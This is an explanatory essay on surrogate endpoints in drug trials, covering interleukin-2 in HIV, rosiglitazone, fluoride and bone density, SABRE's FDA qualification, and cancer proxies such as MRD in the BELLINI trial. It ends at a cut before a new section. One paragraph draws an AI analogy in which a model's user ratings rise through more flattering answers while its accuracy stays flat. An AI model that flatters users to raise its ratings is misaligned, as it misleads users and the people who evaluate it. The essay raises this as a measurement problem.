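Advisers to the FDA attached conditions, according to Relias Media's *New guidance assists HIV drug development*. They wanted lasting suppression of the virus, for example for 48 weeks, and changes in CD4 counts consistent with the changes in viral load.

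Combinations of antiretrovirals, typically three drugs taken together, made resistance much less likely. With these combinations, early treatment did help, as Concorde's investigators had hoped. According to Geffen and Low, a large trial called START settled the question in 2015 in favour of treating people immediately, whatever their CD4 count.

### The interleukin-2 trials

Interleukin-2 is an immune system protein that causes T cells, including CD4 cells, to multiply and live longer. Doctors can inject a manufactured version. Small trials had shown that adding it to antiretrovirals raised CD4 counts well above what antiretrovirals achieved alone, but nobody knew whether patients benefited.

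Investigators designed two trials, SILCAAT and ESPRIT, to answer that by counting illnesses and deaths. *IL-2 in HIV* (Levin, 2009) reprints much of the trials' joint paper. In both trials, they randomly assigned patients to antiretrovirals alone or to antiretrovirals plus interleukin-2, which patients injected twice a day in five-day cycles eight weeks apart. SILCAAT enrolled patients with 50 to 299 CD4 cells per microlitre and planned six cycles. ESPRIT enrolled patients with at least 300 and planned three cycles at a higher dose. Patients could have more cycles later to keep their counts up.

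In each pair, the interleukin-2 group comes first. The two groups in each trial were almost the same size, so the patient counts in the lower rows can be compared directly.

| | SILCAAT | ESPRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,695 | 4,111 |
| Median follow-up | 7.6 years | 7.0 years |
| Extra CD4 cells after one year | 99 | 185 |
| Extra CD4 cells, average over the trial | 53 | 159 |
| Opportunistic disease or death | 110 v 119 | 159 v 165 |
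| Opportunistic disease | 49 v 66 | 68 v 63 |
| Death from any cause | 81 v 77 | 107 v 116 |
| Death not due to opportunistic disease | 70 v 60 | 97 v 106 |
| Grade 4 (most severe non-fatal) events | 203 v 186 | 466 v 383 |

Patients' CD4 counts rose by far more than the 30 to 40 cells that had indicated a real benefit with antiretrovirals, but the patients were no better off.

The investigators also calculated how much benefit the extra cells should have brought. Among ESPRIT patients on antiretrovirals alone, a doubling of the count went with a roughly 60% lower risk of opportunistic disease or death. The interleukin-2 group's counts were higher by an average of 0.099 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the risk coefficient for one unit on that scale was −3.049. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of illness or death in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group, should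 therefore have been:

$$e^{-3.049 \times 0.099} = 0.74$$

In ESPRIT the observed ratio was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.16. In SILCAAT the predicted ratio was 0.80 and the observed ratio was 0.91, with an interval of 0.70 to 1.18. The predicted ratio falls just outside the interval in ESPRIT but well inside it in SILCAAT, so SILCAAT alone can't rule out the predicted benefit. Combining the two trials in the standard way gives a ratio of about 0.93, with an interval of 0.78 to 1.10, against a combined prediction of 0.77. The benefit was therefore very probably smaller than the CD4 count predicted, but interleukin-2 may still have helped a little.

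### Why the extra cells did not help

The investigators offered two explanations. One is that the extra cells did not protect patients. Each T cell recognises particular targets, so extra cells are of little use if they don't recognise the infections a patient meets. Antiretrovirals allow several kinds of CD4 cell to recover, including experienced cells that can respond immediately. Interleukin-2 mostly multiplies cells that have never met an infection or are in long-term reserve. Some of the added cells also resembled regulatory T cells, which suppress immune responses.

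The other explanation is that the cells helped somewhat but the drug's harms cancelled the benefit. Interleukin-2 did cause harm. In ESPRIT, 40 treated patients had serious blood vessel problems, such as deep vein clots, compared with 14 in the control group. The treated group also had significantly more grade 4 events overall.

In the formula for the average change in outcome, $\bar{\beta}$ would be close to zero if the extra cells were useless, and $\bar{D}$ would be negative if the drug did separate harm. These two explanations should produce different patterns of illness. If the cells worked but the drug did damage elsewhere, treated patients should have had fewer opportunistic diseases and more deaths from other causes.

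ESPRIT's figures don't fit the idea of a benefit cancelled by harm. Despite the much larger rise in counts, opportunistic diseases were slightly more common with interleukin-2, and deaths from other causes were slightly less common. Blood clots can't explain why 159 extra cells failed to prevent infections, so the better explanation is that the extra cells protected poorly. SILCAAT's figures do fit the idea. Patients given interleukin-2 had 49 opportunistic diseases, against 66 in the comparison group, and 70 deaths from other causes, against 60, but either difference could be due to chance. The extra cells may have given some protection to patients who had few to begin with.

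A smaller trial, STALWART, gave interleukin-2 to patients who were not taking antiretrovirals continuously. Tavel, Babiker and colleagues report in *Effects of Intermittent IL-2 Alone or with Peri-Cycle Antiretroviral Therapy* that interleukin-2 raised CD4 counts and so delayed the start of antiretroviral treatment, but may have increased the risk of clinical events. They too doubt that the added CD4 cells can prevent opportunistic diseases.

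The two explanations may overlap. If interleukin-2 multiplied cells that suppress immune responses, the extra cells were themselves one of its harms. In ESPRIT, patients who started with higher counts gained the most cells, yet did relatively worse on the drug than those who started with lower counts. The investigators thought this might reflect a real harm but could not rule out chance.

### Rosiglitazone and blood sugar

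In diabetes, the proxy is blood sugar, which doctors often track through HbA1c, the share of a blood protein that has sugar attached. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, describe how rosiglitazone, a drug that makes the body more sensitive to insulin, won approval in the US in 1999 and in Europe in 2000 because it lowered blood sugar and HbA1c. Some early trials had shown more heart problems in patients on the drug. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that in 2000 European regulators asked for a long-term study of heart disease and deaths, which became the RECORD trial.

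Other researchers warned about rosiglitazone before RECORD finished. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack with the drug. Another analysis that year, of four trials with 14,291 participants, found a similar increase in heart attacks and about twice the risk of heart failure, but no increase in deaths from heart disease.

The heart-attack evidence was weaker than it looks from these figures. *Rosiglitazone*, a reanalysis of the trials, notes that many were short, recorded few heart attacks and were not designed to study heart disease, so the result could depend on the statistical method. When interim data from the RECORD trial were added, the increase in the odds of a heart attack fell to 35%. The increase in the odds of death from heart disease fell from 64% to 8%, which was not statistically significant.

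The RECORD trial took 4,447 patients who were already on metformin or a sulfonylurea, two standard diabetes treatments, and randomly assigned them to add either rosiglitazone or whichever of the two standard drugs they weren't taking. After 5.5 years, the hazard ratio for hospital admission or death from cardiovascular disease was 0.99, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. For heart attacks it was 1.14, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63, compatible with either a modest benefit or serious harm. Heart failure clearly increased in the rosiglitazone group. *PPARγ and Its Role in Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that patients on rosiglitazone also took more statins and diuretics, which could have hidden some harm.

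US regulators added a prominent warning about heart problems in 2007. In 2010, Europe withdrew the drug and the US severely restricted it. The FDA then asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-examine RECORD's data, and *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that Duke confirmed the original findings. The FDA relaxed its restrictions in 2013 and removed the remaining special controls in 2015. The heart-attack risk therefore remains unproven, but the evidence still supports the heart-failure risk. The leading explanation for the heart failure is that the drug makes the body retain salt and water, which a blood sugar test can't detect. Jardiance, the diabetes drug that did reduce heart deaths, lowers blood sugar in a different way.

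### How the proxy moved

A proxy can fail when a new treatment changes it in a different way, and the interleukin-2 trials isolate this reason better than either CAST or rosiglitazone does. The laboratories measured the cells accurately, and higher counts still went with less illness in the control groups, which were drawn from the same population. But a patient whose count rises on antiretrovirals usually has less virus as well, whereas interleukin-2 raised counts while leaving viral load about the same as in the control group.

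Applying the FDA advisers' condition for antiretrovirals, that the two measurements should change consistently, would have revealed this difference without a seven-year wait. It would have shown that the evidence from antiretrovirals did not apply to interleukin-2, so the drug needed trials that counted illnesses and deaths. Failing the condition would not have shown that interleukin-2 was useless, because nobody expected it to work by suppressing the virus.

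An AI company could make a similar check. Suppose its users' ratings have tracked how well its models solve their problems, because past models were rated higher when they were more accurate. If a new training method raises ratings as much as earlier improvements did, but accuracy on a checked sample stays flat, something else raised them, perhaps more flattering answers. The company would then need to measure directly whether the new model solves more of its users' problems.

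## Bone density: a proxy shown to hold across drugs

Fluoride greatly increased bone density in osteoporosis patients without protecting them from fractures, much as interleukin-2 raised CD4 counts in HIV patients without protecting them from illness. Researchers later pooled trials of other osteoporosis drugs and found that bone density was a reliable proxy for every kind they had data on.

Osteoporosis weakens bones until a minor fall can break a hip or a bone in the spine. Doctors measure bone mineral density with a DXA scan, which uses low-dose X-rays at two energies to tell bone from soft tissue. Low density predicts fractures well. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH) described a study of 9,704 American women in its *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016), part of an application to US regulators. The quarter of women with the lowest hip density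 broke a hip about ten times as often as the quarter with the highest. In laboratory tests, density accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in bone strength.

### Why denser bones still broke

Sodium fluoride adds bone to the spine, so doctors expected it to prevent fractures there. Kleerekoper notes that uncontrolled studies had suggested it did, but controlled trials had not. In one four-year trial, 202 women with osteoporosis took either fluoride or a placebo, along with calcium. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the spine and by 12% in the femoral neck, the part of the hip that often breaks. But the fluoride group had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance. It also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

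*Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) pooled 11 trials with 1,429 participants. After four years, spine density had risen 16.1 percentage points more with fluoride than in the control group. The risk of a new vertebral fracture was 0.90 times that of the control group (confidence interval 0.71 to 1.14), so fluoride may have helped the spine slightly or not at all. The risk of other fractures was 1.85 times as high, and the increase came mostly at high doses and with tablets that released the fluoride quickly.

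The usual explanation, given by IFP, a US think tank that works on innovation policy, is that fluoride replaces part of the main mineral in bone, making the bone denser but more brittle. *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* also concludes that the denser bone is mechanically weaker. Fluoride may also have moved bone to the wrong places. In the four-year trial, density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone. That loss could help to explain the extra fractures outside the spine, but not why the spine broke as often as before despite being 35% denser, while brittleness could explain both.

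A drug can also raise the reading without adding much bone. Strontium atoms absorb more X-rays than calcium atoms do, so DXA overestimates density in patients who take strontium ranelate, as *Relationship between Change in Bone Mineral Density of Lumbar Spine and Risk* points out.

Doctors often use "bone quality" to mean whatever density misses. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, wants to reserve the term for specific properties that researchers can measure and test, such as the bone's internal structure or the condition of its collagen. Fractures that density fails to predict may have nothing to do with the bone, because some people fall more often or harder than others.

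Regulators had accepted bone density as a proxy, but they became more sceptical after the fluoride results. A 1991 trial of another drug, etidronate, added to their doubts because fractures seemed to rise in one group of patients in the third year. IFP thinks this rise was probably noise, and that regulators would have dismissed it if fluoride had not already alarmed them. From the mid-1990s, companies had to show that a new osteoporosis drug prevented fractures.

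### The SABRE project

In 2013 a group of academics began the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE) to find out whether drugs that raised density more also prevented more fractures. They used only existing trials, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured both. *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), a statement from the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR), reports that they eventually collected individual patient records from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 participants, run by about 15 companies.

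The researchers first analyzed published results from 38 placebo-controlled trials and found that larger gains in bone density went with larger reductions in fractures, according to Contemporary OB/GYN. But the trials measured density at different times and defined fractures differently. With patient records, the researchers could apply the same definitions to every trial, convert readings from three makes of scanner to a common scale, and leave out most fractures caused by major accidents.

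*The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (Vilaca, Schini and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the 22 placebo-controlled trials that had the necessary data, with 122,235 participants. For each trial, it calculated how much more hip density rose on the drug than on placebo, in percentage points, and how much the drug changed fracture risk over the whole trial, on a logarithmic scale. A regression across the trials then gave R-squared and the surrogate threshold effect, which here is the smallest density gain that predicts fewer fractures with 95% confidence.

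| Type of fracture | R-squared, 12 months | R-squared, 24 months | Threshold, 12 months | Threshold, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral, seen on X-ray | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.84% | 1.43% |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.41 | 1.76% | 3.07% |
| All non-vertebral | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.16% | 2.13% |
| All clinical | 0.46 | 0.71 | 1.37% | 2.04% |

("All clinical" combines non-vertebral fractures with vertebral fractures that came to a doctor's attention because of symptoms. Many vertebral fractures cause none.)

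The 12-month threshold is lower because a drug has had less time to build bone. This does not mean that a shorter trial gives better evidence. A drug that raises bone density by 1% in the first year and almost nothing in the second would pass the 12-month vertebral threshold but fail the 24-month one. The R-squared values are higher at 24 months, but the two columns cover slightly different sets of trials, so part of the difference may come from which drugs each includes.

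Some researchers consider a surrogate good if its R-squared is at least 0.65. At 24 months, bone density meets that threshold for vertebral fractures and for all clinical fractures, but not for hip fractures. Hip fractures are the most dangerous kind, and about a quarter of patients die within a year of one. The 24-month hip analysis included only 837 hip fractures, compared with 4,402 vertebral fractures. Its confidence interval for R-squared runs from 0.02 to 0.65, so density could be anywhere from nearly useless to fairly good for predicting a drug's effect on hip fractures. The interval for vertebral fractures is also wide, from 0.33 to 0.84. IFP cites an R-squared of 0.58 for diastolic blood pressure and stroke, a proxy doctors have relied on for decades.

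Crossing a threshold predicts some benefit, but not necessarily a large one. A gain in bone density of about 1.4% is enough to predict fewer vertebral fractures, but Vilaca and colleagues say a 30% reduction would take a gain of 3.0%.

The SABRE team also estimated how much of each drug's benefit the change in density accounts for. *Relationship between bone mineral density changes with denosumab treatment and risk reduction* notes that earlier studies of individual patients had found that this share was small. In the team's preliminary results, which FNIH gave regulators, hip density accounted for 62% of the benefit for vertebral fractures, 65% for hip fractures and 67% for non-vertebral fractures. Those shares are far higher than the share for CD4 count in the HIV trials. Spine density accounted for only 28% of the benefit for vertebral fractures, even though they happen in the spine. Hardened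 arteries and worn joints distort spine density readings in older people, so the hip is the better place to measure even for vertebral fractures.

### Drugs that work in other ways

Most of the trials tested antiresorptives, which slow the cells that break bone down. New drugs are more likely to be anabolics, which stimulate new bone to form, or to have both effects. SABRE's results would be of little use to makers of new drugs if the relationship between bone density and fracture risk differed for each kind of drug.

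There were too few of the other drugs to analyse alone, so Vilaca, Lui and colleagues repeated the analysis with and without them in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (2025).

| Measure | All drugs | Antiresorptives only |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebral, 24 months: R-squared | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Vertebral, 24 months: threshold | 1.43% | 1.41% |
| All clinical, 24 months: R-squared | 0.71 | 0.65 |
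| All clinical, 24 months: threshold | 2.04% | 2.07% |
| Vertebral, 12 months: R-squared | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| All clinical, 12 months: R-squared | 0.46 | 0.51 |

At 24 months, 12 of the 14 vertebral trials are in both columns, so the numbers in the two columns would have been close even if the other two drugs had behaved somewhat differently.

The results for the other drugs are more informative. Odanacatib, which stops bone-dissolving cells from working but leaves them alive, fell on or very near the line. Romosozumab, which both builds bone and slows its loss, raised hip density by about 6% in a year, far more than any other drug, and still fell within the prediction range. Three drugs related to parathyroid hormone prevented more vertebral fractures than their density gains predicted, though their trials were small. One of the three appeared to increase clinical fractures slightly, but its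 density gain was below the threshold, so nobody using the threshold would have predicted a benefit.

The researchers then added three trials with a different design, in which patients took either an anabolic drug or romosozumab, followed by an antiresorptive. In ACTIVExtend and FRAME, the comparison group took a placebo first and then the same antiresorptive. In ARCH, the comparison group took alendronate, an effective drug, throughout.

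| Trial | Women | Extra hip density after about two years | Vertebral fractures, odds ratio | All clinical fractures, hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVExtend | 1,139 | 4.30% | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| FRAME | 7,180 | 5.53% | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| ARCH | 4,093 | 3.81% | 0.50 | 0.73 |

All three gains were above the thresholds for these fractures, and all three trials found significantly fewer such fractures. The thresholds came from placebo-controlled trials of single drugs, so these were correct predictions in a new setting. They were fairly easy predictions, however, because even the smallest gain was nearly twice the threshold for clinical fractures. Vilaca and colleagues add that most participants were postmenopausal women and that none had taken osteoporosis drugs before, so the result may not apply to patients switching from another treatment.

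None of the trials tested fluoride, which is a real counterpart to the invented drug G. Fluoride raised bone density in the femoral neck by 12%, almost four times the highest threshold in the first table. The table covers a different part of the hip and a different length of treatment, but anyone relying on the regression alone would have been confident that fluoride worked.

The drugs in the regression all change how fast cells remove or lay down bone. The resulting bone is still more or less ordinary, and more of it is stronger. Fluoride changes the material itself. Researchers can check whether a new drug belongs to the same class as those in the regression without waiting for fractures, by giving it to animals and testing whether their denser bones are also harder to break. FNIH proposed requiring such tests before any company could rely on density, and according to IFP, a drug like fluoride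 would now fail them before it reached patients.

### What the FDA accepted

On 19 December 2025, according to FDA (2025), the agency qualified density as a validated surrogate endpoint. "Validated" is the highest of three grades:

- A candidate surrogate is still under study, and a company can't win approval with it.
- A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological case behind it but too little evidence from trials. It can support accelerated approval, after which the company normally has to confirm the benefit. Many cancer drugs reached the market this way.
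- A validated surrogate has strong trial evidence that changing it brings a particular benefit. It can support traditional approval without a further trial to prove that benefit.

FNIH first suggested something closer to the middle grade, with accelerated approval followed by confirmation. The FDA went further, and *Osteoporosis Drug Development Boosted By New Bone Mineral Density Surrogate Endpoint* (Sutter, 2026) confirms that density can now support regular approval. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists proxies that have supported either route. The FDA warns there that as knowledge advances, a proxy it has used before may stop being good enough, which happened to density in the 1990s.

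Qualification applies only within a context of use, which is the stated population, intervention and purpose for which the agency accepts a proxy. Here the proxy is the percentage change in total hip density after 24 months, measured by DXA. The agency accepts it for judging experimental treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture, in phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally come just before approval. Within those limits, any company can use the proxy without a new negotiation.

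The decision doesn't cover change in bone density at 12 months, despite the 12-month results, or spine density, or men. It also doesn't let a doctor conclude from one woman's scan that her drug is protecting her, because SABRE tested whether density predicts differences between groups. Kawaguchi emphasises this last limit, which people who supervise AI agents could easily overlook. A score good enough to show which of two models writes better code on average may still be too unreliable for deciding whether to approve a single program.

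Kawaguchi also thinks a drug with a new mechanism may need more evidence. Suppose a drug built normal bone but made patients dizzy. It would pass the animal tests and raise bone density, but patients might fall more often and break more bones.

The FDA's announcement sets no minimum gain in density. It also leaves out a safeguard that FNIH had proposed, a human trial showing fewer vertebral fractures. That trial would have been slow but would have ruled out fluoride.

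### Why it took twelve years

Most of the early work was finding data. Trial records were spread across many companies, and some had changed hands in mergers or licensing deals. Each transfer needed its own legal agreement. IFP, which interviewed three of SABRE's leaders, reports that they did this work alongside their ordinary jobs, on about $2 million over more than a decade, some of it from the National Dairy Council. A single trial that counts fractures can cost more than $500 million, but every company would benefit from a qualified proxy whether or not it had helped pay for one, so none had much reason to contribute.

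The team had assembled and analysed the records by 2018. SABRE was then the first project to take a surrogate all the way through the FDA's qualification programme, and the agency did not accept its full plan until 2022. In March 2024 ASBMR (2024) announced that the FDA would rule within ten months, but the ruling took 21 months.

IFP considers this wastefully slow. Doctors had used density scans since the 1980s, and the trials were already finished. Meanwhile, a trial that counted fractures needed 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, and few companies would run one. IFP expects a trial that measures density instead to need only 500 to 1,000 patients and cost less than $100 million. In July 2025 the FDA let one company, Entera Bio, plan its main trial around density before the ruling. IFP welcomed this decision but objected that private exceptions defeat the purpose of a public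 programme.

There is decent evidence that smaller trials can use bone density in place of fractures. In *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) drew thousands of small simulated trials from the patients in large ones and checked whether density led to the same conclusion as the original fracture results. Agreement levelled off at about 500 patients. Above that size, at least 90% of the simulated trials agreed with the original result in 9 of 11 studies of vertebral fractures, and in all the studies of hip and clinical fractures. Under a stricter rule that allowed for uncertainty in the density gain, the vertebral count fell from 9 to 7. Because the simulations reuse patients who took known drugs, they can show how big a trial should be but not whether a new kind of drug will behave like the old ones.

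The first reason for caution is fluoride, which may have tripled some types of fracture in women who took it to prevent fractures. FNIH itself told the FDA that 95% confidence was not enough given the consequences of a wrong decision, and suggested a standard as high as 99.9%.

Even a valid proxy for fractures can make patients less safe if it replaces the large trial in which doctors would have noticed other harms. Odanacatib's density gain correctly predicted that it would prevent fractures, and a trial of more than 16,000 women confirmed this. But the same trial revealed more strokes, so the manufacturer abandoned the drug. A density trial with 250 patients on the drug would have about a 60% chance of including no cases of a side effect that affects one patient in 500. FNIH recognised the problem and proposed larger safety studies, perhaps after approval. A company that replaces a long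 live trial of an AI agent with a quick automated score also risks missing other harms.

Both sides have a point, but mostly about different years of the wait. The time spent tracking down records and waiting for an overdue ruling protected nobody. After fluoride, it was necessary to check whether density held as a proxy for drugs unlike the antiresorptives, and FNIH's application already listed that question in 2018. The answer appeared in July 2025. The older osteoporosis evidence stayed relevant during the wait because alendronate works the same way now as it did in the 1990s. AI developers replace their models every few months, so evidence gathered that slowly would describe systems nobody uses any more.

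## Tumour measures and survival in cancer trials

Cancer researchers also have to worry about evidence that arrives too late. A trial that waits for deaths can take so long that doctors have stopped using the comparison treatment by the time it ends. The true outcome in these trials is usually overall survival, the time from joining the trial to death from any cause. Three proxies give an earlier answer:

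- Response rate is the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount.
- Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows past a set threshold or the patient dies, whichever comes first.
- Minimal residual disease (MRD) is cancer that remains after treatment in amounts too small for ordinary tests to find. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow, a patient usually counts as MRD-negative if a marrow sample contains fewer than one cancer cell per 100,000 normal ones.

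In *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, Kemp and Prasad (2017) count progression-free survival as a proxy because patients feel nothing when a tumour crosses the threshold for progression.

All three proxies take less time to measure than survival and usually require fewer patients. *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* (Trapani, Tay-Teo and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which a third of the drugs were first approved at least four years before anyone published evidence on survival. In myeloma, response rate has become less useful. According to FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), more than 90% of newly diagnosed patients now respond to new treatments, so a trial might have to be impractically large to show that another drug does better. MRD can still distinguish between patients who respond.

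### How often longer survival followed

Between 2009 and 2014, the FDA approved drugs for 83 uses in cancer. Kemp and Prasad report that the agency based 55 of these approvals on a proxy, with 31 based on response rate and 24 on progression-free survival. For 36 of the 55, nobody had studied the trial-level association between the proxy and survival. A review of 65 such associations found a strong correlation in only 15. The time that colon cancer patients stay free of disease after surgery is one of the good proxies, with a trial-level R-squared of 0.9 across 15 trials.

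Kemp and Prasad also describe a follow-up of 36 cancer drugs approved on proxies. After a median of 4.4 years, trials had shown longer survival for 5 of the drugs and failed to show it for 18, only one of which had clearly improved patients' quality of life. The effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown. For a later group of 47 US approvals between April 2014 and February 2016, Trapani and colleagues report that 19% of the treatments had shown a survival gain by the time of approval, a figure that doesn't include the results of later trials.

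These counts don't mean that 18 of the 36 drugs were useless. A trial can miss a benefit if it is too small to detect a modest gain, or if patients in the comparison group take the new drug once their cancer progresses. Still, nobody could tell most patients taking these drugs that they would live longer.

Ciani and colleagues cite an estimate that trials with a proxy as their main outcome overstate benefits by more than 40% (ratio of odds ratios 1.46, confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). At that ratio, if trials measuring outcomes that matter to patients found 20% lower odds of a bad result, similar trials measuring proxies would be expected to find about 45% lower odds. The estimate covers medicine generally, and because it compares different trials, some of the gap may come from differences in the treatments they tested.

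The way trials measure progression can add to the exaggeration. In a breast cancer trial of everolimus, progression-free survival rose by 6.5 months but overall survival did not improve. Kemp and Prasad suspect that side effects led some of the sickest patients to leave the everolimus group. If analysts stop counting those patients before their cancer progresses, the rest of the group looks healthier than it should.

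### Accelerated approval

The FDA's accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, is for drugs that treat serious diseases and offer an advantage over available treatments. It accepts a middle-grade proxy, but the agency can require a confirmatory trial and withdraw the drug if that trial fails. Yet 30 of the 55 proxy-based approvals between 2009 and 2014 were traditional approvals, which don't require the drug's efficacy to be confirmed afterwards.

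The process worked for bevacizumab, though slowly. The FDA approved the drug for a type of breast cancer in 2008 because it extended progression-free survival by 5.9 months. Later trials found more side effects but no gain in overall survival or quality of life, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011.

A confirmatory trial can be necessary even when an early trial has measured survival. In a phase 2 trial, olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma, extended progression-free survival by 2.5 months and overall survival by 11.8 months. The larger phase 3 trial found no survival gain. By then, according to Trapani and colleagues, sales of the drug had exceeded $200 million.

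Congress has since strengthened the programme through the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval (FDA, 2024), and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug whose confirmatory trial fails.

### BELLINI

Venetoclax blocks BCL-2, a protein that helps some cancer cells survive. Doctors already used it against other blood cancers when the BELLINI trial tested it in myeloma. The trial enrolled 291 patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted treatment after one to three earlier therapies. All of them received two standard drugs, bortezomib and dexamethasone. The investigators randomly assigned two-thirds to also take venetoclax and one-third to also take a placebo.

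FDA (2019) published the interim results, which had a median follow-up of about 18 months. The last row of the table comes from the final analysis, at about 46 months. Its death counts are from *Exploring the current molecular landscape and management of multiple myeloma patients*, and its percentages are from Cortese (2025), *Venetoclax Combo Achieves Mixed Results in Relapsed/Refractory Multiple Myeloma*.

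| | Venetoclax (194 patients) | Placebo (97 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| MRD-negative | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Median progression-free survival | 22.4 months | 11.5 months |
| Deaths at interim analysis | 41 (21%) | 11 (11%) |
| Deaths at final analysis | 78 (40%) | about 36 (37%) |

Venetoclax did better on all three proxies, but at the interim analysis its hazard ratio for death was 2.03, with a confidence interval of 1.04 to 3.94. Progression-free survival improved even though it counts deaths as well as progression, because venetoclax prevented or delayed more progressions than it added deaths. In March 2019 the FDA halted enrolment in BELLINI and in other myeloma trials of the drug.

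The final result was less alarming, with a hazard ratio for death of 1.19 (interval 0.80 to 1.77), as Kumar, Harrison and colleagues (2025) report in *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone*. Between the two analyses, about 24% of the surviving venetoclax patients died, compared with about 29% of the surviving placebo patients, so the excess deaths came early. The trial therefore doesn't establish that venetoclax shortens life over four years. Even so, patients who took it went a year longer without progression but did not live longer.

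Infections explain part of the early excess of deaths. *Novel Non-Immunologic Agents for Relapsed and Refractory Multiple Myeloma* reports 14 deaths during treatment in the venetoclax group, 8 of them attributed to infections, and one in the placebo group. Serious infections were about equally common in the two groups (28% and 27%), so a safety check that only counted them would have missed the problem. Unlike the extra CD4 cells in the interleukin-2 trials, the proxies here measured something useful, since venetoclax was controlling the cancer, but they could not detect deaths from other causes.

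The drug may still help some patients. In those whose cancer cells had swapped material between chromosomes 11 and 14, median progression-free survival was 36.8 months with venetoclax and 9.3 months with placebo. The hazard ratio for death was 0.61, but the confidence interval was 0.16 to 2.32, so the drug could have greatly reduced the death rate in this group or more than doubled it. The excess deaths were mainly among patients who lacked this change and had low BCL-2. Kumar and colleagues advise against using venetoclax in the general population of patients with relapsed myeloma.

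### The vote to accept minimal residual disease

On 12 April 2024, five years after the BELLINI warning, the FDA asked its cancer advisers whether the evidence supported MRD as a basis for accelerated approval in myeloma. They voted 12 to 0 in favour.

Two research groups had pooled patient records from many trials, and the FDA ran its own analysis. The table shows the FDA's results for patients who, after 12 months, had no cancer detectable by ordinary tests and were MRD-negative. The odds ratio compares their odds of staying progression-free past a given time with everyone else's. The last two columns show the trial-level association.

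| Patients | Comparisons between treatments | Odds ratio for individual patients | R-squared, progression-free survival | R-squared, overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly diagnosed, fit for a transplant | 13 | 3.4 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Newly diagnosed, not fit for a transplant | 7 | 7.3 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Relapsed or resistant | 4 | 7.7 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Of the three patient groups, MRD predicted individual patients' outcomes best in relapsed patients, the kind BELLINI enrolled. Its predictions of which treatment would do better were weakest in this group, but four comparisons are too few to settle that. When the FDA pooled all three groups, R-squared for progression-free survival rose to between 0.51 and 0.61. But the agency concluded that nobody had demonstrated a trial-level association between MRD and overall survival in any of them.

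The FDA also calculated a surrogate threshold effect from the pooled data: a drug had to raise the odds of MRD negativity at least 3.82-fold to predict longer progression-free survival. For example, if 25% of the comparison group became MRD-negative, at least 56% of the treated group would have to do so. In BELLINI the odds ratio was about 15, far above the threshold, and progression-free survival improved. This comparison is rough because only one placebo patient became MRD-negative and the FDA's measure was slightly stricter. The association with overall survival in relapsed patients was too weak for the FDA to calculate a threshold.

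According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), the advisers agreed unanimously because of the strong association in individual patients and because it is biologically plausible that less remaining cancer should be better. They also thought the proxy could speed up drug development, especially for newly diagnosed patients, and some trusted the accelerated approval programme to protect patients if the proxy proved unreliable. Most thought the results in relapsed patients were weaker probably because those trials had fewer patients. Some worried that trials designed around MRD would miss side effects, and a few acknowledged that MRD might not track survival perfectly.

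The FDA's advisers knew about BELLINI from the agency's briefing. They were deciding whether MRD was good enough for a provisional decision. I2TEAMM, one of the research groups that proposed MRD, said that its analysis did not justify replacing progression-free survival altogether. The group also argued that MRD could expose an ineffective treatment years earlier.

The vote is defensible if each trial has a comparison group and keeps following patients. BELLINI had both, which is how the investigators discovered the deaths. If everyone in the trial had taken venetoclax, an 82% response rate would have looked impressive, and nobody could have said whether a 21% death rate was too high.

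The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 mostly follows this reasoning. The FDA prefers randomised trials and lets a company use one trial to support accelerated approval with MRD and then traditional approval with later results. The company should finish enrolling patients before it analyses MRD, and should track overall survival at least as a safety measure. But the guidance also permits trials without a comparison group. It was still a draft in April 2026, and companies don't have to follow it.

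According to the guidance, there is too little evidence to use MRD in some settings, including long-term maintenance treatment and early conditions that may turn into myeloma. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance* that some respondents want the FDA to extend the guidance to other blood cancers. Those cancers would need their own trial-level evidence.

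### How later treatment changes the relationship

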